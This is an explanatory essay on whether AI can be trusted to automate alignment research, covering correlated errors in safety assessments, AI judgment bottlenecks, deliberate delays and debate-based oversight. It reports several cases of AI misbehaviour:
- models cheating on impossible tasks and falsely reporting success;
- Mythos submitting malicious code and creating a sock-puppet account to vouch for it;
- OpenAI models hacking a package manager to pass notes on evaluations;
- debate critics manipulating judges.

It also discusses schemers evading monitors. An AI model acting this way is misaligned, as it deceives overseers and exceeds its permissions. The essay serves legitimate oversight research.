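Wentworth also gives the example of someone who buys a desk, chair and screen that hold their neck at an awkward angle. The buyer may not work out why their neck aches, and manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Critics reply that the buyer is still much better off than someone who has to build a chair. That is true of chairs, but Wentworth argues that one hard-to-check property that is essential to safety would be enough to block the plan to automate alignment research.

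A commenter in the discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that selecting the research that looks most promising to reviewers also favours research that fools them. Another participant thinks it is very unclear how big this problem is. Journals and funders also reward human researchers for work that looks good, and science has still made progress.

Checking work is usually easier than doing it when the work is shown and the reviewer has to confirm particular claims. It may not be easier when the reviewer has to confirm that nothing important is missing, as with a finding that an AI system is safe.

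### How honest agents could reach the wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers could miss catastrophic mistakes even if no AI system were trying to deceive them. They imagine a series of AI systems, each helping people study whether the next is safe to deploy. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal report or one person's judgment.

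The paper sets aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents might sabotage the research, or everyone might fail to find a solution and know it. Its concern is that people might believe they had succeeded when they had not. The argument goes as follows:

1. The research has to produce an assessment that is accurate and also shows a low risk.
2. Nobody can safely watch what a very capable system does when it has the power to cause a catastrophe. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and measurements of a model's internals. Someone has to judge what the results reveal about the real system.
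3. Someone also has to combine many results whose errors may have common causes.
4. People make systematic mistakes at both of these tasks. Agents that learn from human approval will make such mistakes too, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
5. In most fields, later failures expose mistakes. Here, the failure could be the release of a misaligned system, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

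There is good evidence that alignment researchers rely on proxies and that whole scientific fields have often shared mistakes. Physicists corrected their mistakes because their ideas were easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to confirm. But nobody knows how often people make systematic mistakes when they assess the safety of AI, because nobody has the correct answers to compare their assessments with.

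A proxy can mislead even when it is measured accurately. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Engineers had tested whether the automation met its specification, but it took outside researchers who studied how people use machines to show that pilots could lose track of its mode.

### Ten tests with a shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues show why combining results is difficult with an example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Together, the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

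The paper doesn't put numbers on this, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, before any testing, the odds that a system is scheming are even. A safe system passes every test, and a scheming system passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the remaining risk is

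(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case every system passes. The chance that a scheming system passes all ten becomes 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, and the remaining risk is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%

The risk is now more than 90 times higher, although none of the results has changed. Running more tests of the same kind barely reduces it:

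| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that a shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

To get the risk below 1%, researchers would have to be about 99% sure of the assumption. Using tests that depend on different assumptions would also help. If five tests relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 10% chance of being wrong, passing all ten tests would leave a risk of about 1.6%.

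A perfect record also gives researchers a reason to doubt the tests. In the example with one shared assumption, ten passes raise the probability that the assumption is wrong from 10% to about 18%, because every test produces a pass when the assumption is wrong.

Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They priced bundles of debt using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model looked reasonable while house prices were rising, but the combined position was disastrous once they fell.

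Researchers can identify some shared assumptions, for example when two papers use the same tool to examine a model's internals, but others are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that results can be connected as a group even when no two of them are. Suppose someone tosses two coins and also records whether they match. Knowing any one of the three facts reveals nothing about the others, but knowing two reveals the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

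People could protect themselves by trusting AI-written research less. One critic of the argument expects them to treat millions of AI-written papers like thousands of human ones, so the main harm would be slower progress rather than false confidence. This is plausible, but it is hard to know how much to discount the research. In the example, ten tests are worth only about 3.3 independent ones, and a hundred are worth hardly any more. Someone who counted every test at half its value would estimate the risk at 3% after ten tests and almost zero after a hundred, when the actual risk would still be about 9%.

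### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find errors harder to spot in research done by AI. The evidence for these reasons varies a lot.

The best-supported reason to expect errors to go unnoticed is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Similarly, in experiments with model judges, the judges' scores kept rising after the quality of the work had stopped improving. In Redwood Research's trials, runs that cheated looked better to reviewers than they should have. The reviewers in these cases were AI systems, so applying the results to human experts reading research requires some extrapolation.

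AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Human researchers are unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test in a similar way even if the file had a harmless name. However, there is no good measurement of how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

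A third concern is that errors may be more correlated in AI research than in human research, since many agents share the same weights, training data and reward models. In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas. This suggests that their errors may be correlated too, but the result is about ideas, not errors. Human researchers also learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, and nobody has shown that their errors are less correlated than those of AI agents.

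The volume of research could also cause problems. A safety assessment might draw on far more results than any human team could produce, which leaves more room for hidden connections between them, and reviewers may have to hurry. Agents can already produce work in bulk, but these effects on safety assessments are still predictions.

The most speculative reason is that aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments people can't follow. These might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from enormous amounts of data. So far, the human researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment have been able to understand the methods their agents invented.

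Current models make errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures describe behavior on tasks that models can't honestly complete, so they aren't error rates for ordinary research. Many such errors are easy to catch today. It is reasonable to expect them to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify, but past error rates can't confirm this because they exclude the errors that reviewers missed.

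People still choose most of the measures that agents optimise. Errors would spread further if agents designed these measures too, because a subtle flaw in one could affect every later project that optimised it.

### Judgment at every step

One way to limit the danger would be to let AI do the clearly defined work and have people check the judgment calls. Jacob Pfau, who helped make the argument about safety assessments, doubts that people can separate the two kinds of work. In a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, he points out that even writing a project's code involves dozens of small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. These judgments occur throughout the project, so checking them all would be impractical.

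Pfau adds that human science can work without every researcher having excellent judgment, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the field could lose this source of correction.

Leike agrees that correlated errors are a concern. But he expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. If people notice a recurring error, they can change the agents' instructions to avoid it. He also thinks that most of the small judgments don't matter much.

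Leike may be right that most small decisions don't matter, but reviewers still have to find the ones that do. Suppose a project involves 200 small decisions, and two could change its conclusion. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has about an 81% chance of missing both. A good reviewer would do better by checking the decisions that seem most likely to matter, but important decisions can look trivial. For example, GPT-6 Astra's misleading finding in Epoch AI's trials came from a token limit, which looks like a routine setting.

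Pfau also worries that agents' judgment will become harder to trust as they move beyond work that people have done. Leike replied that a human-level researcher doesn't have to go far beyond human ability, so developers can collect examples from today's alignment researchers. Pfau answered that speed is also a problem, because an agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week may develop a sense of what is worth pursuing that it can't explain, much as experienced scientists do. People would then have to follow that sense without understanding it or give up much of the agent's productivity. No experiment has yet shown that this happens.

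### What people can still judge

Leike replies more generally that people only have to evaluate an AI about as capable as they are, whose work they can still understand. This answers the worry about incomprehensible arguments, at least for a while. It is a weaker answer to the worry about mistakes that a whole field shares, since people can understand work that contains such a mistake and still miss it.

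Carlsmith expects people to do better than that with experimental alignment research, because they have a good record of evaluating similar sciences. Companies also want AI that can do other kinds of science, so they have a strong incentive to solve the general problem of evaluating its research, but he warns that the solutions might arrive too late. He also notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and may not have this for an AI.

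Experimental results need interpretation, as a critic of Carlsmith illustrated with measurements of how quickly nerve cells reabsorb chemical signals. Some methods gave about 10 milliseconds and another about 1 millisecond, and repeating the experiments would not change either result. According to the critic, the method that gave the shorter time rested on a false assumption about what it was measuring. It may have measured how long the chemicals take to leave the gap between cells, which can happen before the cells reabsorb them. Carlsmith replied that scientists could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. They could, but only after somebody suspected the assumption, and a reviewer who sees only the 1-millisecond result may have no reason to.

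Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less than it first appears. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go badly wrong even if every individual result is correct. There is good evidence that people can evaluate individual experiments, but very little about how reliably they can use hundreds of them to judge whether an AI is scheming.

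Even if people can understand each piece of research, they may not have time to read it all. Anthropic's August experiment on ten known faults produced 1,601 attempts. One person spending half an hour on each would need about 20 working weeks. An agent could select the most important results for people to read, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its selection.

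## Whether slow progress on judgment buys time for safety

People would have more time to check alignment research if AI's weak judgment delayed the arrival of dangerous AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Weak judgment might slow AI down without anyone choosing to. But the delay would make AI safer only if weak judgment held back dangerous capabilities more than it held back alignment.

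### Two dates

The comparison involves two dates: when AI gains a dangerous capability, and when developers have alignment methods good enough for AI with that capability. The safety margin is

margin = date of dangerous capability − date of adequate alignment

A negative margin means that the danger comes first. Suppose that, without any judgment bottleneck, the dangerous capability would arrive in five years and adequate alignment in six. The bottleneck could then change the margin in three ways:

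| Effect of slow judgment | Dangerous capability | Adequate alignment | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | Year 5 | Year 6 | −1 year |
| Delays both by 3 years | Year 8 | Year 9 | −1 year |
| Delays capability by 3 years, alignment by 1 | Year 8 | Year 7 | +1 year |
| Delays capability by 1 year, alignment by 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | −3 years |

In the last case, dangerous AI arrives a year later than without the bottleneck, but the period without adequate alignment grows from one year to three. Greenblatt's view is closest to this case. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, Greenblatt said that weakness on hard-to-verify tasks hurts capabilities research less than safety research, because so many parts of capabilities research are easy to check.

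However, people can do alignment research while they wait for AI with good judgment. Suppose adequate alignment takes eight years of work at human speed, AI with good judgment does that work four times faster, and dangerous AI arrives one year after AI with good judgment. If AI with good judgment arrives in year 3, the remaining five years of work take 1.25 years, so alignment is ready three months after dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in year 6, the remaining two years of work take six months, so alignment is ready six months before dangerous AI arrives. The later arrival delays dangerous AI by three years but alignment by only two and a quarter.

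This is the best case for slow judgment buying time. It requires that people can make steady progress without much help from AI, and that what they learn from today's models still applies to much more capable ones.

### Which dangers depend on judgment

Weak judgment should delay some dangerous capabilities much more than others. A program can easily check whether an agent has broken into a computer network and reached its target, and developers can build as many practice networks as they like.

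Progress has been fast. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results measure capability and don't show what the public versions will do for a user.

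Political manoeuvring is at the other extreme. Patel's test for an AI that beats people at any job is whether it could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson, the future US president, in 1940s Texas politics. A developer can't rerun those elections thousands of times, and an alliance may take years to bring any benefit. Long-term strategy and running a large institution are hard to train for the same reasons. Patel expects tasks like running a business or negotiating a trade deal to be very difficult to turn into self-contained training exercises.

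Greenblatt thinks AI could transform the world without hard-to-verify skills such as political judgment, if it excelled at designing chips and robots, building factories and improving AI. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships, telegraphs and Maxim guns, but no idea how to handle Parliament. Weak political judgment would therefore delay one route to a catastrophe but leave others open. Progress on factories and robots should still be slower than progress on hacking, because physical tests take longer and cost more than simulated ones.

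Developers can accidentally teach models to conceal bad work, which seems to depend on judgment, by penalising only the cheating they catch. Greenblatt worries that companies will discover some cheating long after it happened and train against it, so that models learn to keep bad work looking good for longer and under closer inspection. A model might then learn to hide its faults long before it could plan a political campaign.

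### Whether mistakes would give early warning

Weak judgment could help safety, because a misaligned AI system that plans badly would be bad at conspiring against people. It might act too early or misjudge what people would notice, and so reveal its misalignment while people could still correct it.

Greenblatt described an incident that fits this, in which Anthropic's Mythos wrote malicious code but couldn't fool the person who had to approve it. During a hacking exercise run by the UK institute, the model submitted a change containing the code to a public software project. The project's maintainer refused it, so the model created a second account to vouch for the change, but the maintainer refused again.

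Patel reported a less reassuring incident, in which OpenAI's internal models hacked into a software package manager and used it to leave one another notes that helped them on evaluations. Nobody noticed for more than a month, until the package manager failed. These models also eventually made a visible mistake, but the warning came late and partly by luck.

Patel expects AI would cause smaller disasters before it could take over the world, and hopes people would then insist on a solution. For example, if an AI killed a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, society might refuse to continue until developers could show it wouldn't happen again.

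Greenblatt also expects warnings of increasing severity, but thinks people might waste them in two ways. The United States and China might recognise the problem and carry on because neither wants to fall behind. Or companies might train models not to repeat the particular incidents, without removing the underlying tendency. Incidents would then become rarer while the worst ones became more serious, which people could easily mistake for progress.

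Greenblatt says this has roughly been the pattern since early 2025, apart from a recent rise in bad behaviour. Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether a fix is real. Greenblatt still finds it plausible that fairly ordinary measures would be enough if companies accepted the expense and delay.

Early warnings can improve safety only if people respond by slowing capabilities or speeding up alignment. They are also most useful for behaviour that people can recognise as bad, whereas an error in a safety assessment may cause no incident until the company has released the system.

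### If automated research comes first

The period in which AI is powerful but has weak judgment could be short. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in around 2031 and to beat people at every job in around 2033, but after seeing the first happen would expect the second probably less than a year later. These estimates are consistent, because the difference between two median dates need not equal the median gap. Suppose AI is equally likely to automate AI research in 2028, 2031 or 2040, and then beats people at every job one, two or one years later, respectively. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, but the median gap is one year.

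Kokotajlo takes a similar view. In his November debate with Erdil, hosted by Patel, he said the limitations of current AI would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research was fully automated and progress accelerated.

Patel raised the good objection in August that automated researchers would have to find out whether their changes had improved the next model's judgment. OpenAI learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing by evaluating it and trying it in practice, but nobody can quickly test whether a model can run a country. The automated researchers could therefore produce a model that did better on everything they measured but still lacked political or strategic judgment.

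Greenblatt replied that developers could hold back some training tasks to test whether a model's skills transfer. They could also give it unfamiliar real-world work lasting a few days and use the results to estimate how it would handle longer work. Even if these methods failed, he argued, AI that was good only at research and engineering could still be transformative. The short tests would help with learning on the job but would be less informative about decisions whose consequences take years to appear.

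If Greenblatt is right about the speed, the lag in judgment reduces the margin for safety. Until judgment catches up, AI would do the most checkable parts of capabilities research very well but the subtle parts of safety research carelessly, which Greenblatt calls a "sloppocalypse". Greenblatt says it is already easier to hire someone who can improve a training method than someone who can foresee the risks it will create.

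The outcome would depend on which of two processes moved faster. AIs doing research might become careful and trustworthy enough to make each new generation better aligned, or they might pass on faults they had learned to hide while people understood the systems less and less. Even well-meaning AIs with good judgment might report that they couldn't solve alignment before the next, more dangerous system arrived. Greenblatt thinks they would then need governments to slow development.

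Erdil doubts that automated AI research will speed itself up this much. If progress is slower, AI with good judgment might have years to work on alignment before any system becomes too powerful to control. The argument that slow progress on judgment buys time therefore depends heavily on this feedback loop being weak.

### Whether the market will solve the problem

Companies also have commercial reasons to improve AI's judgment and people's ability to evaluate it. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this should give alignment researchers some comfort. Difficulty evaluating AI's work also slows capabilities research and makes it harder for companies to develop valuable products in fields such as biology. If alignment research is about as hard to evaluate as biology, the methods companies develop for evaluating AI's work on cancer could also help make AI safe.

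He gives several reasons this is only partly reassuring. One is that mistakes in other fields usually do less harm. A company can repeat a failed training run, but may not get a second chance after trusting a dangerous system.

Progress on judgment could also come too late to help alignment. Companies might concentrate on automating AI research and turn to biology only near the end of an intelligence explosion, when little time remained for alignment. Or they might never learn to evaluate difficult work directly, and instead train AI on checkable tasks until its skills transferred to everything else. That might require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme. A scheming AI could also do honest work in biology and sabotage only the alignment research, so its success in biology would be weak evidence that its alignment research was sound.

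A critic of Carlsmith adds that companies may be able to make money without learning to evaluate an AI's work. An owner could give an AI $100,000 and reward it only after the owner has withdrawn $1 billion and spent another year checking for illegal conduct, without having to understand any of the AI's decisions. Such delayed rewards are hard to train on, as Carlsmith points out, but an AI that already pursued long-term goals might need little of that training. Commercial demand would then produce AI that achieves measurable results, but do much less to develop the evaluation that alignment needs.

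Demand is therefore most likely to help with work that can be judged with enough effort, such as reviewing code or interpreting ordinary experiments, because many customers want those problems solved. It is less likely to help with finding out whether ten safety tests share a false assumption, because hardly any customers need to know that.

### Delay by choice

Companies and governments can also delay dangerous AI deliberately, but the measures announced so far would delay it only slightly. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

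Postponing a training run by six weeks has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, which the postponed run may then use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) warns about this build-up of unused improvements and proposes delaying the use of new models instead of their training.

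Anthropic is trying a version of this too. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei has proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect, assuming that companies keep the rule throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
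|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait for each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The waits add up over successive AI models, but research continues during each wait with the best one already in use, which is only slightly worse. Even if each wait stopped all progress, the total delay would be modest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude, and six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

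All these estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. That is longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's earlier proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

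In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Slow progress on judgment avoids this problem because it affects all of them, even if they have no agreement to slow down. But nobody can control how long this delay lasts or what it holds back.

A deliberate delay can be limited to capabilities research. Anthropic's 14-day rule works this way, so its alignment researchers can use a new model immediately. Thirty-seven days gained this way would add at least 37 days to the margin if alignment work continued at full speed, while three years of slow progress on judgment would add nothing if it also set alignment work back three years.

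Christiano thinks companies should start slowing down now. He recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises his position as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

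Christiano's main reason for acting early is security. If a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, someone could steal the system or the methods behind it and continue the work, so a late pause might gain very little time. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also doubts that they could currently recognise when development was going wrong, which makes it risky to rely on early warnings.

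Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without real-world experience, could still be so capable that people had very little chance of controlling it. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, when there may be very little time to check it.

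## What follows for oversight research

If an intelligence explosion leaves little time to check solutions, researchers have to improve their methods for overseeing AI before it begins. Their priorities should depend on which part of the bottleneck worries them most.

### Better measures, better judgment or fewer hidden errors

Leike thinks measurable work may be enough, which is a reason to build better measures of alignment and have AI agents try to improve scores on them. *Alignment is not solved* lists the existing measures. Performance gap recovered is used for weak-to-strong supervision, scalable oversight and unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model knows without using labelled answers. Automated auditing is used for the models that companies release. Automated red-teaming is used for AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned.

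It is unclear how much this list covers. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten measurable faults, class scalable oversight as hard to supervise, while Leike classes it as measurable. Both can be right, because researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered, but only on questions with known answers. The measures also need work. Rosu and Wang trained an auditor whose realism score tripled, but only from 4.6 to 14.0.

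Greenblatt worries more about judgment, and thinks the field has invested too little in making AI better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. The aim is to improve this skill more than AI's other skills, because a general improvement would also speed up capabilities research. Greenblatt roughly guesses that a third of the risk comes from AI that schemes before it has made human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from more capable systems later. By then, people should ideally have handed safety work over to AI, and how well that goes depends on the judgment of the AI doing the work.

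Even so, Greenblatt would put about 1.5 times as much effort into the early schemers as into the handover, because it is harder to find work that improves the handover without also improving AI in general. If effort should be divided in proportion to risk multiplied by progress per hour, these numbers imply that an hour spent on early schemers produces about three times as much progress as an hour spent on the handover. One commenter doubted this, arguing that there is plenty to try in handover work, such as building training environments for automated alignment researchers. Another replied that people can judge the results only until AI does better research than they do.

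Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people to carry out well-specified research and instead back researchers with good taste. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, is partly a bet on the same idea. It aims to gather experts, give them many chances to choose research directions, and collect data from which models can learn to choose better. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million in initial funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

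Resolution also wants to combine theory with experiments, so that bad ideas have to pass two different checks. Suppose 10 good ideas and 50 bad ones pass an experiment that measures the wrong thing, so repeating it wouldn't help. A theoretical check that kept the good ideas and independently rejected 90% of the bad ones would leave 10 good and 5 bad, raising the share of good ideas from 17% to 67%. But the theory will cover only simplified cases, and Resolution isn't confident that automated research will work in time. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is more hopeful than some. At a debate in August, he strongly disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

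Bowkis and colleagues fear errors that nobody notices, so they prioritize combining evidence correctly and predicting when skill at one task will transfer to another. Both priorities matter for a plan by Jacob Steinhardt of the nonprofit Transluce. His *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) proposes training one model on a large collection of experiments performed on another, then on many oversight tasks with verified answers. People could then ask it fuzzy questions, such as whether the other model has an objective it would deny having. Whether its answers deserved any trust would depend on how well its skill at the verified tasks transferred to these questions.

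A theory of how neural networks learn might eventually predict this. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes a step in that direction. Resolution's agents turned a theorem behind one such theory into about 600,000 lines of computer-checked proof in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. A researcher had first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed published mathematics, so the result shows how cheap theoretical work has become when it is well specified. The proof doesn't yet predict how any model will behave.

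### Breaking a safety question into parts

Scalable oversight could help with all of these programmes if it let people judge fuzzy work reliably. Suppose developers want to know whether their next system is scheming. Their main evidence is an honesty test that caught several small models which researchers had deliberately trained to lie. Nobody can check the conclusion directly, but people can divide it into smaller questions:

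| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Did the code run the test as described? | An engineer, or another program |
| Did the test catch more liars than chance would explain? | A calculation |
| Could the models tell that they were being tested? | More experiments, and someone to interpret them |
| Would the test also catch a system that had learned to scheme by itself? | Judgment |
| How much should the result count alongside all the other evidence? | Judgment, and knowledge of what the results have in common |

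Each question may need dividing again. If every claim rests on five smaller ones, there are 625 claims four levels down, too many for a person to check. Debate is meant to avoid this. One AI defends the assessment and another attacks the part that seems weakest. They argue about that part, then about the weakest part of that, until they reach a claim the judge can check, which is the only one the judge has to settle.

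Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI. The winner earns the reward, so an AI should learn to give answers that survive criticism, provided true answers are easier to defend than false ones. After training, developers can use the AI's answers without holding a debate.

The method stops working when some of the small questions are still fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. Experts may disagree about the fourth question in the table however finely anyone divides it. Dividing still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment. Small errors also add up over many parts. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to check every part, but a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the debate towards the part the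 judge is likely to get wrong.

Judging each part of a safety claim correctly may not be enough to judge the whole claim. Suppose a scheming system escapes notice only if a monitor and an audit both miss it, and each misses it 10% of the time. The system escapes 1% of the time if the two fail independently, but 10% of the time if any trick that defeats one also defeats the other. For the same reason, the ten passed tests discussed earlier were less reassuring when they shared an assumption.

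Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true, so it has no good way to combine such probabilities. The judge could also ask how often the audit fails when the monitor does, but ten safeguards can succeed or fail in 1,024 combinations, which are too many to ask about one by one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineers, who sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks make the calculation manageable, but they can include only the connections that somebody has noticed.

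### What debate achieved in 2026

Most recent experiments use mathematics or code so that researchers can hide the correct answers from the judge and use them afterwards to check the results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind first trained a model on mathematics with only a model judge to score it. The judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell. When a second model criticised each solution before the judge scored it, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak. This form of debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

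The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and announcing catastrophic flaws. This made accuracy collapse in early trials, so the researchers limited how much of the critic's writing the judge could see. But a subtle flaw may take more space to explain than the limit allows.

*RL on Debate Games* (July 2026) describes similar behaviour with a judge much weaker than the debaters. In one version, the critic learned to say that a solution looked correct, then call it wrong in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept improving.

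A model can learn from a faulty verifier that still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so debate may work for training even when the judge's verdicts are poor. But relying on the same judge to decide whether a finished safety assessment is right would be a mistake. The experiment's reported results also cover only one random starting point for each set-up, and with a stronger judge, debate had no clear advantage over simpler training.

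It isn't clear that the adversarial part of debate contributes much to accuracy. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used a less resource-intensive substitute for training. Models wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and the researchers selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Letting the solver reply helped further on code and visual puzzles, but hurt on formal proofs. However, selecting the most damaging criticisms was almost no better than using ordinary ones.

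Jacob Pfau, who co-founded Resolution and leads its scalable oversight work, looked into why. Pfau found that extra criticisms helped a lot when the judge's scores were averaged over them, but picking the strongest criticism helped very little, except on code when the solver could reply. Pfau was surprised that debate of this kind did about 20 percentage points better, since recent work had found that elaborate ways of combining answers do no better than a majority vote.

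That is a useful gain, but averaging only removes noise, so any error the critics share remains. On a hard-to-supervise task, debate needs a critic that finds flaws others miss, and these experiments give little evidence that training critics to win produces one. Arcadia Alignment notes that its questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference.

The judge also has to be good enough to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. One pairing that worked had Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, but the gap between those models is small compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

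Africa gives some practical reasons why debate research has gone slowly, even at Google DeepMind. Judges on a panel made errors that were too similar, and researchers lacked good datasets on which to measure improvement. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest starting on fuzzy tasks by training with a small judge and using a more powerful one, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal when a model was fooling the small judge, but not when it was fooling both.

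### Tests with a hidden answer

To test whether a method improves human judgment, researchers need fuzzy tasks whose answers they know but the people or models being tested don't. One solution is to use tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out an early version of this design, using tasks at which specialists succeed but unaided people and AI systems fail.

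Novices first judge the work alone, then with the help of a method such as debate, and researchers compare both sets of verdicts with the experts'. If novices are right 55% of the time alone and 73% with help, and experts are right 91% of the time, the method has closed half the gap. But novices often fail because they lack knowledge that an AI can supply. Experts on AI safety may know all the relevant facts and still share a false assumption, and a method that helps novices a great deal could do nothing to correct it.

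Finished research that came out after the model's training data ends is another source of hidden answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, asking it to continue, and comparing its choices with those of the human team. They also propose having non-experts tackle solved problems with the help of agents, in teams organised in different ways, to see which kind of team most often reaches the right result.

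Researchers could also use the same projects to test transfer, by training copies of a model on different easy-to-supervise tasks and seeing which copy makes the best research decisions. Older models would give them more projects to choose from, because more research has appeared since those models' training data ended, but findings about a weak model may not hold for a strong one. Published results can also be wrong, and failed research often leaves no public record.

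Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well agents combine evidence by having them forecast groups of related events. Suppose a party has an even chance of winning each of five neighbouring states. An agent that treated the states as independent would give the party a 3% chance of winning all five, but a polling error shared by all five states could make a sweep far more likely. After enough elections, researchers could tell which agents allow for such connections. Safety tests may be connected in less familiar ways, so doing well on elections would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting an agent to combine their results.

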